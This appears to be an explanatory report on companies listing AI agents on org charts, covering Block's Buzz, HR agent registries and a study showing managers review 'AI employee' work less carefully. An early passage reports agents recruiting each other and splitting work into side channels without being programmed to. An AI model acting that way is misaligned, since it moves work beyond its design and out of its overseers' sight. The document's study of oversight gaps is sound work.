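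Agents in Buzz can also direct other agents. In *Buzz!*, an engineer describes often having one expensive model direct a group of cheaper ones that research, write, test and review at the same time. These agents have recruited each other and split work into side channels without being programmed to. The log makes this easier to follow, but the engineer may be supervising an arrangement they didn't design.

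### Builderlab

Block introduced Builderlab at an event in San Francisco in November. According to 商傳媒, Dorsey said there that Block had built the tools because it needed them, and was opening them up because it thought the business opportunity was far larger than Block.

As described at the launch, Builderlab lets developers customise agents and extend them with plug-ins. Interviewees discussed assigning agents overnight work instead of prompting them one step at a time. Faye reports that Block plans to give the software away and charge for hosting it, a common way to make money from open-source code. Paul Gillin, an editor who covered the event for SiliconANGLE, reports that Block said little about how it would sell the product.

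A customer would get the tools without most of what makes them useful at Block. Because Builderbot has access to all of Block's code and conventions, it can change a service that an engineer has never touched. Block's staff also spent at least two years adapting their work to agents. The furniture shop could rent a receipts agent within minutes, but the shop would still have to write down how it handles receipts.

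### Membership and the org chart

PYMNTS's headline calls Buzz's agents "real employees", and Block's *Open Source* page calls them "first-class teammates". Belonging to a workspace gives an agent some of what a place on an org chart would. The agent has a name that colleagues can look up, limits on what it may do, and a person who authorised it.

But the owner of an agent isn't necessarily its manager. Suppose the engineer who set up the receipts agent moves to Cash App. She could still be its owner in Buzz while the team at Square gives it all its work. An org chart would have to show who is responsible for the agent's results, probably the head of that team, whereas Buzz records who authorised the agent. These can easily be different people unless someone keeps the authorisations up to date.

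Many agents also wouldn't last long enough to list on an org chart. *Buzz!* describes opening a channel for a single bug, having a lead agent divide the work, and closing the channel when the bug is fixed. A chart that included every agent in such a group could be out of date within hours. Listing only agents with a continuing job, such as reviewing all changes to the receipt code, would make more sense.

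Block isn't known to publish an org chart that lists agents. Its Builderbot announcement, its *Introducing Buzz* (2026), the engineers' post and the documentation don't mention one, and Ahuja didn't say in the quoted October remarks that Block has one. Block could make a rough version fairly easily, since Buzz already links each agent to its owner, but someone would then have to decide who answers for each agent's work.

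## Which companies list AI agents, and how many

Block isn't known to list agents on its own org chart, but Ahuja said in October that she had heard of "a couple companies" that do. Since 2024, several companies have described agents as staff. People in the field often call such an agent an AI employee, meaning it has a standing role in the company, often with a name, a job description and a human manager. Companies use the term quite differently, though. One may give an agent only a name, while another keeps a file listing the agent's manager, permissions, budget and performance record.

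### Companies that describe agents as staff

Lattice, which makes HR software for managing employees, announced in summer 2024 that it would give AI workers employee records and onboard, train and manage them like people. It dropped the plan after protests. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, notes that Lattice had laid off 15% of its human staff, which probably made the reaction worse.

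A commentary published by SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, called the plan a misstep but said Lattice had found a real problem. It predicted billions of agents and argued that companies would need to confirm each agent's identity, authorise its actions and control it. An ordinary software account with a password and a list of permissions does much of that. Lattice might have avoided most of the anger by offering the same controls without calling the result an employee record.

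The bank BNY has used similar language with less trouble. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) quotes BNY's statement that it has "digital employees" that "work on their payments team". BNY therefore assigns its agents to a team, which is much of what a box on an org chart conveys, but the quoted words don't mention a manager or a chart.

For the idea of a "work chart", Wiles and colleagues cite a 2025 article in which one of Microsoft's AI product leads predicted that agents would "kill" the org chart. The prediction is partly advertising, since Microsoft sells agents and has marketed them as a way to "scale your team". It isn't evidence that Microsoft lists agents on its own chart. The term "work chart" was in use at least nine months before Ahuja spoke, so she probably did say it, and the transcript probably isn't a mishearing of "org chart".

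Cloudflare's president, Michelle Zatlyn, told the same panel that her company now hires "both employees and agents", Estrada reported. She may mean that Cloudflare treats agents somewhat like new employees, for example by giving them a manager and a place on the org chart, or just that it buys and builds a lot of them.

A logistics company that Wiles and colleagues don't name has gone further. A senior executive there told them that an agent, which they give the pseudonym Orion, has a job description, a clear role and performance targets "just like anyone else". The executive called it "technically an equivalent peer on your team". This is the most detailed description from a company that uses such an agent and isn't known to sell one. The executive didn't say in the quoted passage who manages Orion, and calling it a peer doesn't make clear who is responsible for it.

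Vendors are turning the idea into products. In August 2026 the Boston company CollectivIQ launched Digital Direct Reports, a system that gives each AI agent a first and last name and a role, with matching tools and permissions, and logs what it does. The product's name implies a reporting line, but there is little evidence of its use. *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that CollectivIQ tested the agents at Buyers Edge Platform, whose leaders also founded CollectivIQ. The article's other example, Mohegan Gaming, is still "exploring" what the agents could do in purchasing.

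Beeline's software, which companies use to manage workers who aren't on their permanent staff, treats agents more like contractors. In September, Beeline and a partner, Insygna, announced that customers could also use it to onboard agents, issue them credentials and track their costs, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Beeline and Insygna Partner to Bring AI Agent Cost Controls* (2026). The contractor comparison is in some ways better, because a company pays an agent's usage costs only while it works and can end the arrangement without severance. This is also the only one of these cases described as recording costs, which a finance chief such as Ahuja would presumably want to see.

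These cases make Ahuja's secondhand claim more believable but don't confirm it. BNY and the logistics company come closest to confirming it, but neither is known to have published an org chart that lists an agent.

### An agent's entry in HR software

A company that wants to list its agents no longer has to design the records itself. In October, isolved, an American supplier of payroll and HR software, announced a feature called Agent View. Kihlström (2026) posted the announcement, *isolved Places AI Agents on the Org Chart Alongside People*, eight days after Ahuja spoke. isolved says each agent gets an assigned manager, a performance record and an escalation path alongside the human employees, which is very nearly what Ahuja forecast.

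Workday, a much larger supplier, calls its register of agents the Agent System of Record. In a July guide for administrators, Workday (2026) explains how customers can register agents from Workday, agents from its partners and agents they built themselves.

The table shows what the furniture shop might enter if it registered its invoice agent, next to what isolved claims its software records and what Workday describes in its guide.

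| Part of the entry | The shop's invoice agent | isolved | Workday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The bookkeeper | A named manager, with a successor if that person leaves | No manager among the listed fields |
| Permissions | Read the inbox and order book, and prepare payments but not send them | Access that the company can review or revoke | The agent's own permissions, or those of the person using it |
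| Performance record | Invoices matched, and mistakes the bookkeeper corrected | Performance monitoring and reviews | Counts of sessions, users and tasks, for Workday's own agents |
| Escalation path | Unusual invoices go to the bookkeeper, then to the shop's owner | A path for every agent | Not among the listed fields |
| Retirement | The shop ends the agent's access | Offboarding | Deactivation, which the company can reverse |

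#### Owner

An agent's ownership matters most when its owner leaves. If the bookkeeper resigns, the invoice agent will keep preparing payments even if nobody has taken over from her. In a blog post, isolved calls such agents "orphaned" and claims that almost no company has anyone managing them. isolved sells a remedy, so it has a reason to exaggerate, but the problem is real. Block's Buzz cuts off an agent when its owner leaves the workspace. isolved's *Workforce Capital Management* describes a less disruptive solution, in which another manager takes responsibility for the agent and it keeps working. The shop would probably prefer this, since it still has to pay its suppliers.

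Workday says an agent's definition contains its name, a description, its skills, the tools it uses and the way it runs. Workday also records who built the agent and on what platform. The list doesn't include a human manager, although when it announced the product, Workday named "Who owns them?" as one of the questions companies struggle to answer about their agents. The guide's example is an agent that changes employees' job titles. Its definition includes the tools it needs (one to look up workers, one to check authorisation and one to change the title), but not who would have to explain a wrong title. A company could keep that information somewhere else, such as on an org chart.

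#### Permissions

Workday's guide is much more exact about permissions. In delegate mode, an agent acts for a particular person and can do only what that person could do. If a sales assistant at the shop asked the agent to change a supplier's bank details, Workday would check whether she may use the agent, then whether she may change bank details herself. If she may not, the request would fail, even though the same request from the bookkeeper would succeed.

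In ambient mode the agent acts as itself, usually on a schedule or when something triggers it, with its own system account and permissions. If the invoice agent prepares payments overnight, no employee's permissions limit what it can do, so a mistake in its own could be expensive. Workday's audit log distinguishes the two modes, so an auditor could see whether the agent changed the bank details alone or on the assistant's behalf.

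#### Escalation and performance

An escalation path sets out who reviews work that the agent shouldn't finish alone. The shop might send any invoice from a new supplier, or for more than $500, to the bookkeeper. These rules are fairly dependable because the software can check them. isolved also wants people to supervise an agent when its confidence is low, which is less dependable because an agent that confidently matches an invoice to the wrong order won't escalate it.

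Those mistakes should appear in the performance record, if the shop keeps a good one. isolved's *The Agent Nobody Developed* recommends reviewing an agent's output to see how it handled particular cases, and giving it more to do only when a supervisor decides it is ready. For the invoice agent, the bookkeeper might check 50 past payments before letting it pay small bills on its own. This takes time, so a busy shop may skip it.

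Workday's standard reports count how many people use an agent and how often. Like Block's counts of code changes, they measure activity rather than the quality of the work. An agent that gets half its invoices wrong might even score higher than a good one, because people would have to keep going back to it.

#### Retirement

When the shop no longer needs the agent, it can deactivate the entry in Workday. Employees can then no longer see the agent, but administrators can still see it and reactivate it. An old entry is worth keeping for a while because a supplier may dispute a payment months later. isolved also lets customers pause an agent or revoke its access at any time, which the shop would want to do as soon as it noticed something wrong.

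#### Software or staff

isolved's case for its product is that an agent's failures are employee problems, and that HR should therefore own them. Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group, a co-author of the study by Wiles and colleagues, takes nearly the opposite view. He told Rogelberg that an AI "can't be hired or fired" and is "just a piece of software". Kropp seems to be right about what an agent is. But a register doesn't depend on settling this, because he and isolved agree that a person has to be responsible for the agent's work. A company can keep a named owner and an escalation path for a piece of software, as many already do for their important databases.

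It is hard to tell how many companies use these registers. isolved claims that its platform serves more than 200,000 employers and nine million employees, or about 45 employees per employer, but most of these customers may never open Agent View. Workday's *Agent System of Record* cites over 11,500 organisations, but that figure covers all Workday customers. The register needs no separate purchase, so sales figures wouldn't show how many customers use it.

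### The survey of 1,261 managers

The best evidence on how common the practice is comes from a study by Emma Wiles of Boston University and three co-authors at the Boston Consulting Group's research institute. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance. Of these, 23% said that their organisation lists AI agents on its org or work charts, and 31% said that its leaders present AI as a teammate or employee.

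If those answers are roughly right, Ahuja's "couple companies" was a large understatement. Wiles and colleagues think theirs is the first systematic record of the practice. Others have since repeated the figure, which can make it look better supported than it is. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) gives "nearly 1 in 4", from an article in *Harvard Business Review*, and Rogelberg gives "more than 20%", but both figures come from this survey.

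#### Where the practice is most common

Wiles and colleagues compare the managers who reported a listing with those who didn't. Of those who did, 31% worked at companies with more than 10,000 staff, against 17% of the rest. One can turn this around to estimate how many managers at such companies reported a listing, treating everyone who didn't answer yes as a no:

(0.23 × 0.31) ÷ (0.23 × 0.31 + 0.77 × 0.17) ≈ 35%

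The same calculation for other groups gives these estimates.

| Group | Share reporting agents on a chart |
|---|---|
| All managers surveyed | 23% |
| Companies with more than 10,000 staff | 35% |
| The smallest companies | 15% |
| Technology | 28% |
| Financial services | 26% |
| Managers below director level | 30% |
| Directors and vice-presidents | 20% |
| Executives | 17% |

Size makes a bigger difference than industry. Large companies have more processes to hand to agents and more need of a chart, since nobody at a company of 10,000 can keep track of everything from memory. Technology and finance are only slightly above average, so Block, which belongs to both, isn't in a uniquely receptive industry.

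Executives were the least likely to report agents on org charts, which is odd because they approve the charts and would seem to know best what is on them. Some of them probably run small companies, where the practice is rarer. Or the junior managers may have been thinking of their own teams' workflow diagrams, which an executive might never see.

#### What the managers were agreeing to

The exact statement was "My company has AI agents listed on our org and/or work charts". A note defined agents as software or tools that take on tasks or roles, as opposed to people who work on AI. This definition is broad. If a finance team's diagram of how it pays suppliers includes the step "software matches invoice to order", the team's manager could truthfully answer yes, though the software has no manager or job description and might not use a language model.

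The managers' other answers suggest that this happened fairly often. Of those who reported agents on a chart, only 51% said their leaders present AI as a teammate, while 76% said their leaders present it as a tool (they could choose both). So about 12% of all the managers (51% of 23%) both reported a listing and had leaders who present AI as a teammate. That is probably a better estimate for anything resembling Orion, and it would still be a lot of companies.

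Some respondents may also have agreed with whatever they read. Managers who reported agents on a chart were more likely to say that their company presents AI as a tool, a teammate and a way to advance a career. They were also twice as likely to say that it dissuades people from using AI (18% against 9%). A big company can encourage AI in one department and forbid it in another, so these answers could both be accurate. But if 5% of the sample had ticked yes out of habit, they would make up over a fifth of the 23%.

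#### Managers are not companies

Wiles and colleagues counted managers, several of whom may work for the same company. Big employers have far more managers than small ones, so they make up more of the sample. A third of the managers worked at companies with more than 5,000 staff, which are a tiny fraction of all companies. A count of companies would consist mostly of small ones, and the estimate for the smallest companies in the survey was 15%.

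The managers weren't a random sample either. Wiles and colleagues recruited them through an expert network, a firm that finds professionals to answer clients' questions. They had to work in the private sector, have at least two years' experience and regularly review other people's documents. About 85% were in the United States, and about 81% used language models at least once a week. The survey reached few managers who rarely use AI, so it probably underrepresents companies that rarely use it.

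Sampling error matters much less than these problems. With 1,261 respondents, the usual margin of error on the 23% figure is a little over two percentage points either way. Asking 10,000 managers from the same network the same question would reduce that margin but leave the other problems much the same.

#### Comfort with the idea

About a week after the survey, Wiles and colleagues invited the managers back for a randomised experiment on how they review AI's work, then asked them about AI employees. Among managers told that an AI tool, not an employee, had drafted the experiment's documents, 33% of those at companies without agents on an org chart said they would be comfortable having one there. The share was about nine points higher at companies that already listed agents, though the evidence for that difference is fairly weak.

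More of them, 57%, were comfortable managing an AI employee. So a good number of managers would supervise an agent but would rather not see it on the chart. These views are consistent, because supervising an agent is a task, while a place on the chart suggests something about the agent's standing relative to the people there. That is roughly what people objected to in Lattice's case.

Kropp told Rogelberg that managers put agents on charts partly in the hope that employees will accept them more readily. This doesn't seem to be working very well if fewer than half are comfortable with the result even at companies that do it.

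### Why other surveys give different figures

Most surveys about agents ask whether organisations use them, which is a much easier test to pass than listing them in org charts. Wiles and colleagues cite two surveys from 2025. In McKinsey's, 23% of organisations had adopted agents. In *MIT Sloan Management Review*'s, 35% had, and another 44% planned to soon.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the finding about charts. If 35 of every 100 companies use agents and 23 list them, about two-thirds of the companies with agents have put them on a chart. With McKinsey's figure, all of them would have. Neither result is believable, given that Block itself runs thousands of automated code changes a month and isn't known to list the agents that make them. The surveys must be measuring different things. Under the definition Wiles and colleagues used, a manager can count simple automation as an "agent",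 and their sample leans towards large companies and people who use AI. Adoption could also have grown between the surveys.

No survey has yet asked companies to produce their org charts. A researcher could ask a random sample of companies whether any software appears on the org chart that employees see, whether that software has a named human manager, and when the company added it. The share of companies listing software would probably be well below 23%, but it would measure what Ahuja predicted.

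### When the practice began

Wiles and colleagues date their survey to January 2025, but they may have meant January 2026, since their draft is from March 2026 and they consulted several of its sources that February. The date affects how fast the practice appears to have spread. A figure of 23% would be surprisingly high for agents in the modern sense in January 2025, when Block was only just releasing goose to the public, and easier to believe a year later.

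Either date is well before Ahuja's panel. Lattice had proposed employee records for AI workers more than two years earlier, and BNY was describing digital employees on its payments team in the same year. Workday's register was available to customers by July 2026. Paul Cheek told Stoller in September that he hadn't found a company using his chart of access and spending authority, but that chart is much more elaborate than a box with an agent's name in it.

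Ahuja was therefore right that some companies already listed AI agents on their org charts, and the rest may soon do the same. At least seven months before Fortune's headline that agents "could start appearing" on org charts, Wiles and colleagues had written about nearly 300 managers who said agents were already on them.

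## An experiment on managers who review an "AI employee"

In the second half of their study, after the survey of org charts, Wiles and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to test whether managers check a document less carefully when they think an AI employee wrote it. This matters to any company where a person's approval is the last check on an agent's work, as it is for about 15% of Block's code changes.

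On average, calling the author an AI employee made no measurable difference. But the label did seem to matter among the 23% of surveyed managers whose organisations already list agents on a chart. When the label was used, these managers caught fewer errors, asked more often for somebody else to check, and felt less responsible for the result. This finding is based on about 60 managers in each group.

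### Three stories about the same documents

Of the 1,261 managers surveyed, 857 came back for the experiment. Wiles and colleagues excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Each had 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. They could highlight, flag and comment on anything that looked wrong.

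The researchers randomly divided the managers into three groups. All three got the same drafts, but each group read a different account of where the drafts came from.

| Group | Managers | Who wrote the drafts | What else the managers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 261 | The manager, using an AI tool | The manager had only recently started using the tool |
| AI employee | 274 | ALEX-3, "your AI employee" | ALEX-3 joined the team six months ago as a direct report and appears on the department's org chart |
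| Human employee | 278 | Alex, "your employee" | The same as for ALEX-3, and Alex came from a similar role at another company |

The experiment ran from 9 to 16 January 2026, according to its entry in a public registry of trials (Bedard, 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*). The March 2026 draft of the paper wrongly dates it to January 2025. The survey took place just before the experiment, so its figures on org charts also describe early 2026. The team registered the experiment three days before it began and expected about 790 usable participants, close to the number they got.

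### Scoring a review

A reviewer can fail by missing errors or by flagging passages that are fine. Recall is the share of the errors that a manager caught, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that were right. Wiles and colleagues combined them in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the five budgets contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 12 passages, eight of which are errors. Her recall is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40, her precision is 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67, and her F1 is 0.50. F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so she couldn't score well by flagging everything. If she flagged 200 passages, including all 20 errors, her recall would be 1.00, but her precision would be 0.10 and her F1 would be 0.18.

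The first of these imaginary reviews is close to the average in the AI tool group, where managers caught 41% of the errors, 70% of their flags were right, and their mean F1 was 0.48. They missed nearly 60% of the errors even when they believed they had produced the drafts themselves with a tool. For a company that relies on a human in the loop, this is a bigger problem than anything the experiment found about labels. Four minutes per document is not long, but many real approvals get less.

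The managers then chose whether to escalate, that is, to ask for another person's review before signing off. When escalating carried no penalty, 98% did so. Wiles and colleagues had expected that, so they also offered the choice with prize tickets at stake. A manager who escalated gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half. Under that rule, only 45% escalated.

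Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

### What the label changed

Across all 813 managers, the AI employee label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Mean F1 was 0.003 lower in the AI employee group than in the AI tool group, with a margin of error of about ±0.04, so the label could have a small average effect but is unlikely to have a large one.

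The next table covers only the managers whose organisations already list agents.

| Outcome | AI tool group | Change with AI employee | Change with human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | −7 points | +5 points |
| Escalated with tickets at stake | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points | +6 points |
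| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points | No AI involved |

In relative terms, F1 fell by 16% and escalation rose by 44%. At organisations that don't list agents, the same label barely changed any of these numbers.

The human label had no such effect. If anything, managers who thought they were reviewing a person's work did better and escalated less. In the March draft, Wiles and colleagues describe the human label's effect on escalation as close to zero, which is true of all managers together but not of this subgroup. In a later version, which the blogger Ragnar Heil summarised in November, they give the difference more weight and report that managers checked more of a human employee's work themselves and asked for less extra review.

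### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call an accountability wedge, the gap between who people feel is responsible for an AI system's error and who can be held responsible for it.

Their example of an AI employee is an invoice agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews but can't release a payment until a human manager signs off. Suppose Heath Ledger matches an invoice to the wrong order. If the manager thinks of it as a tool, like a spreadsheet, the mistake is hers and she has a reason to look for it. If she thinks of it as an employee, she is supervising someone else's work, and part of the blame seems to belong to that employee. A human employee would bear part of the blame, because the company can withhold his bonus or dismiss him. But the company can't penalise Heath Ledger, so nobody takes on the responsibility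 that the manager gives up.

Wiles put this more simply to Dunham (2026) in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, saying that if people start calling their spreadsheet Steve, they may come to believe that Steve made the mistake. Some managers already talk this way. One told the researchers that when an AI errs, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". According to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, another works with an agent named Kevin, and after an error people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

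The explanation also covers why the label had an effect only at some organisations. A manager who has seen agents on her own company's chart has more reason to take the term "AI employee" seriously than most managers, to whom it is just a phrase in an experiment.

But the results for the human label don't fit this account well. That label moved about 12 points of responsibility to the manager's team, which included Alex, yet managers checked his work no less carefully. So sharing responsibility with an author is not enough to make people careless. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee as neither a tool nor a person, but that describes the result more than it explains it. One possible reason is that managers read a person's work partly to teach him. Their willingness to coach the author rose by eight points from 85% with the human label, but didn't rise with the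 AI employee label.

Managers could also be checking less for a sensible reason. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical paper, models workers who weigh the effort of checking against its benefit to themselves. It finds that some will check less even without bias or confusion about blame. A manager at an organisation that lists agents may have worked with good ones and so expect ALEX-3's drafts to be sound.

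The rise in escalation counts against this, because a manager who trusted the drafts would have little reason to ask for a second opinion. Wiles told Dunham that managers don't necessarily think the work is good but feel that "it's already not my job". The later version of the paper calls this a "hot potato" effect, since asking for another review also creates a record that the manager didn't sign off alone.

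The ticket rule complicates this reading, though, because it rewarded escalation by anyone who had caught fewer than half of the errors. The average manager had caught well under half, so escalating was the right choice for most of them, whatever the label. Under the AI employee label, the subgroup's decisions about whether to escalate matched their performance better, by about 17 points. Some of these managers may have been avoiding blame, but some had probably skimmed the documents and knew it.

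### Whether a second review makes up the difference

Managers who reviewed an "AI employee" caught fewer errors but requested more second reviews, which could catch some of the errors they missed. The experiment ended before anyone did those reviews. A rough calculation shows how much the final number of errors depends on them.

Suppose the documents contain 100 errors, and a second reviewer catches 37% of those the first missed. In the AI tool group, the first reviewer catches 37 errors and half the managers escalate. In the AI employee group, the first reviewer catches 30 errors and 72% of managers escalate.

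AI tool: 37 + 0.50 × 0.37 × 63 ≈ 49 errors caught

AI employee: 30 + 0.72 × 0.37 × 70 ≈ 49 errors caught

On these assumptions, the company finds as many errors as before but pays for 44% more second reviews. That expense matters, particularly for a company that has just followed Ahuja's recommendation to dismiss the people who checked work before it reached the final reviewer.

The calculation probably makes the AI employee look better than it should. Errors that one manager misses tend to be harder for the next one to spot, and a second reviewer who also thinks of ALEX-3 as a colleague may check no better than the first. In a company with no second reviewer, none of the loss would be recovered.

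### How much weight the result can bear

The draft doesn't give the number of managers in the experiment whose organisations list agents, but it can't be large. If they made up 23% of each group, there were about 60 in the AI tool group and 63 in the AI employee group. For F1 the numbers are closer to 55, because about 100 managers submitted no reviewed documents and got no score. The 22-point rise in escalation amounts to about 14 people.

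The estimates are very uncertain because the groups are so small. The draft's charts show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% and make it easier for a result to look significant. Based on the standard errors in its tables, a 95% interval would run from roughly −0.13 to just below zero for the change in F1, and from about 8 to 36 points for escalation. The label could reduce error-catching seriously or hardly at all, while the evidence for an effect on escalation looks stronger.

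Chance is a bigger worry when researchers find no average effect but then find one in a subgroup, because there are many possible subgroups. Wiles and colleagues also split the managers by daily AI use, industry and company size. If the label had the same effect in listing and non-listing organisations, a gap between them as large as the one found would turn up about 3% of the time for F1 and 0.4% of the time for escalation. A strict correction for four splits multiplies those figures by four, to 12% and 1.6%, so only the escalation result stays below the usual 5% threshold.

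That correction is too strict if the team planned from the start to compare organisations by their org charts. But the public part of Bedard's registry entry doesn't mention org charts, and the full analysis plan isn't public. Heil writes that this comparison wasn't the main one the team had registered.

The other splits do help the paper's case in one respect, because splitting by company size, industry or how often managers use AI doesn't reproduce the pattern. Company size could have been the cause, since large companies are more likely to list agents. But the label moved less than one point of responsibility onto the AI at companies with more than 1,000 employees, compared with more than five at smaller ones.

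#### What the experiment didn't randomise

Each manager saw a randomly chosen label, so comparing labels within the subgroup is fair. But whether an organisation lists agents was not random, and organisations that do differ in other ways. For example, 71% of their managers have a boss who encourages them to use AI, compared with 53% elsewhere. These managers are also more likely to say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% versus 59%), although they scored slightly worse in the AI tool group.

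So the experiment suggests that the words "AI employee" weaken oversight at organisations that have put agents on their charts. It doesn't show that the chart itself weakens oversight, because these organisations may have a culture that explains both the listing and the effect of the words. To test the chart itself, a company would have to list agents in a random half of its departments and compare the mistakes that got through.

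The stories differed in more than the label. The tool was new to the manager, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and people reasonably check an unfamiliar tool more closely. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because the human Alex had also been there for six months. But the comparison would have been fairer if the tool had also been in use for six months.

ALEX-3 also worked at an imaginary company. A manager who misses an error in a real budget may have to explain it to her boss, and after six months with a real agent she would know what it tends to get wrong. The documents were all text. When an agent changes code, automated tests usually check the work before a person sees it, so a careless approval may do less harm than it would with a text document. It may do more harm when the agent pays invoices.

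A field trial now under way at a large consulting firm won't settle this either. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes the trial, in which employees can train AI coworkers on their own knowledge. The firm randomises who gets credit for creating them, through recognition and promotion opportunities, and whether it combines similar ones. The results should show a good deal about why people build such agents, but less about how carefully anyone checks them.

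Wiles's three co-authors work for the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sells advice on adopting AI. There is little sign that this interest influenced the analysis, since the March draft plainly states the null average result. It may have had more influence on how the findings reached business readers.

### How 16% became 18%

In May, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues presented the study in *Harvard Business Review*. BCG's summary of that article, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), refers to a study of more than 1,200 managers and reports that they "identified 18% fewer errors" when AI was framed as an employee. It doesn't mention that this figure comes from a subgroup of a little over 100 managers. More than 1,200 managers took the survey, but the analysis of the experiment includes only 813. For all managers, the share of errors caught fell from 41.1% to 40.8%, a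 relative drop of less than 1%.

The 18% figure is less of a problem. The March draft's 16% refers to F1, a score that also counts false alarms. The share of errors caught fell from 37% to 30%, a drop of 19%, so 18% fits the phrase "fewer errors" better. Dunham, reporting on a version dated 1 July, gives about 16%, and Heil gives 17% from the version he read in November. With a sample this small, the differences between these figures are not meaningful. Both Dunham and Heil say the effect appeared only where organisations already list agents.

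Kropp and colleagues also told business readers that in the randomised experiment, humanising AI could "erode professional identity and trust", and Krass repeats this. The March draft has no experimental result for either. Its evidence comes from the survey, where managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate or employee had less trust in how the company would use AI and worried more about their jobs, but were also more optimistic and keener to adopt AI.

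BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article by Bedard and Kropp, is more careful on this point. It links a 13% rise in uncertainty about professional identity to how leaders framed AI, but this correlation could easily have another cause. Leaders who talk about AI teammates may also be cutting jobs, which would give their managers good reason to worry whatever the software was called.

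The "AI employee" label had no clear effect on managers' job worries, their excitement about AI, or their wish to learn about it and adopt it. This is evidence against leaders' hope that a friendly name will win people over, but about 90% of the managers already wanted to adopt AI, which left little room for improvement. The label also didn't change how managers would spend money. Nearly nine in ten chose to put money into the AI system rather than spend the same amount on hiring more staff.

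### A named owner for every agent

Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent a human owner who is explicitly accountable for its work, setting minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and designing escalation to add to careful checking rather than replace it. They don't tell companies to stop using agents or to take them off the org chart. Kropp told Fortune (2026) that some person has to be responsible for the process, and that companies can't let people "transfer the responsibility mentally".

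Suppose the furniture shop's invoice agent has prepared 40 payments for Friday. On an ordinary approval screen, the bookkeeper sees that the agent prepared them and clicks a button to approve them. With the remedy, the screen would name her as the person responsible for these payments. She would have to confirm that she had checked every new supplier, every payment over $500 and ten of the others. If she wanted the shop's owner to look at a payment, she would first record what she had checked and what she was unsure about. The payment would remain her responsibility unless the owner accepted it.

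A reporting line alone probably wouldn't achieve this. ALEX-3 was already the manager's direct report on her department's chart, and managers in the subgroup still assigned part of the responsibility to the AI. The "assigned manager" in isolved's Agent View is a useful start, but the company also has to tell the manager, before she begins her review, that she answers for the agent's errors. Wiles and colleagues cite earlier research in which people scrutinised material more closely when they expected to justify their judgments. They didn't test this remedy, though they could have added a fourth group whose instructions named the manager as accountable.

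The remedy could also go wrong if the agent's owner and the reviewer are different people. A manager who receives a draft from another department's agent has an even better excuse to skim it, because there is now a named person to blame. A named person would have to be responsible for each approval as well as for each agent.

A more serious objection is that the person named as an agent's owner may be blamed for what they can't control. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) argues that naming one person can shift blame from the companies that build and deploy an agent onto the nearest employee, who "signed off on a system they did not design". The title borrows a term that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used in 2019 for people who absorb the impact when an automated system fails. If the bookkeeper has ten minutes to review 40 payments and can't change the agent's settings,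 her name on the screen protects the shop's owner more than the suppliers.

This is an argument for giving owners more power rather than having no owners. The bookkeeper would need the authority to pause the agent, limit what it can pay and refuse work she has no time to check. Without a rule, people don't know who should be held responsible when AI systems fail. Managers in a Wharton study said this was unclear, according to *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026).

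*Harvard Business Review* published BCG's advice not to treat agents like employees two months after it had published nearly the opposite advice. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, and expects this to make people readier to adopt them. The disagreement is mostly about the word "employee". Fuller also wants humans to stay responsible for oversight and risk, and a company could follow his whole plan while calling the agent software. If the experiment is right, calling it software would be the safer choice at organisations that already list agents on their org charts.

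### Using methods from human management

An owner also has to organise the agent's work and correct its mistakes. Ahuja's comparison of agents with people suggests that ordinary management methods would help, and some do. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, used management research to design a system of agents that proves mathematical results. The system explores several lines of reasoning and has a team check each promising answer. On 23 very hard problems, the same model solved about eight (35%) with agents working independently and about 18 (78%) with this arrangement. They also found that agents, like committees, are prone to groupthink, and to superstitious learning, which in people means drawing the wrong lesson from a success or failure. A manager's experience of dividing up work and arranging independent checks should therefore help an agent's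 owner, but after correcting the agent she would still have to test whether it had learned what she meant.
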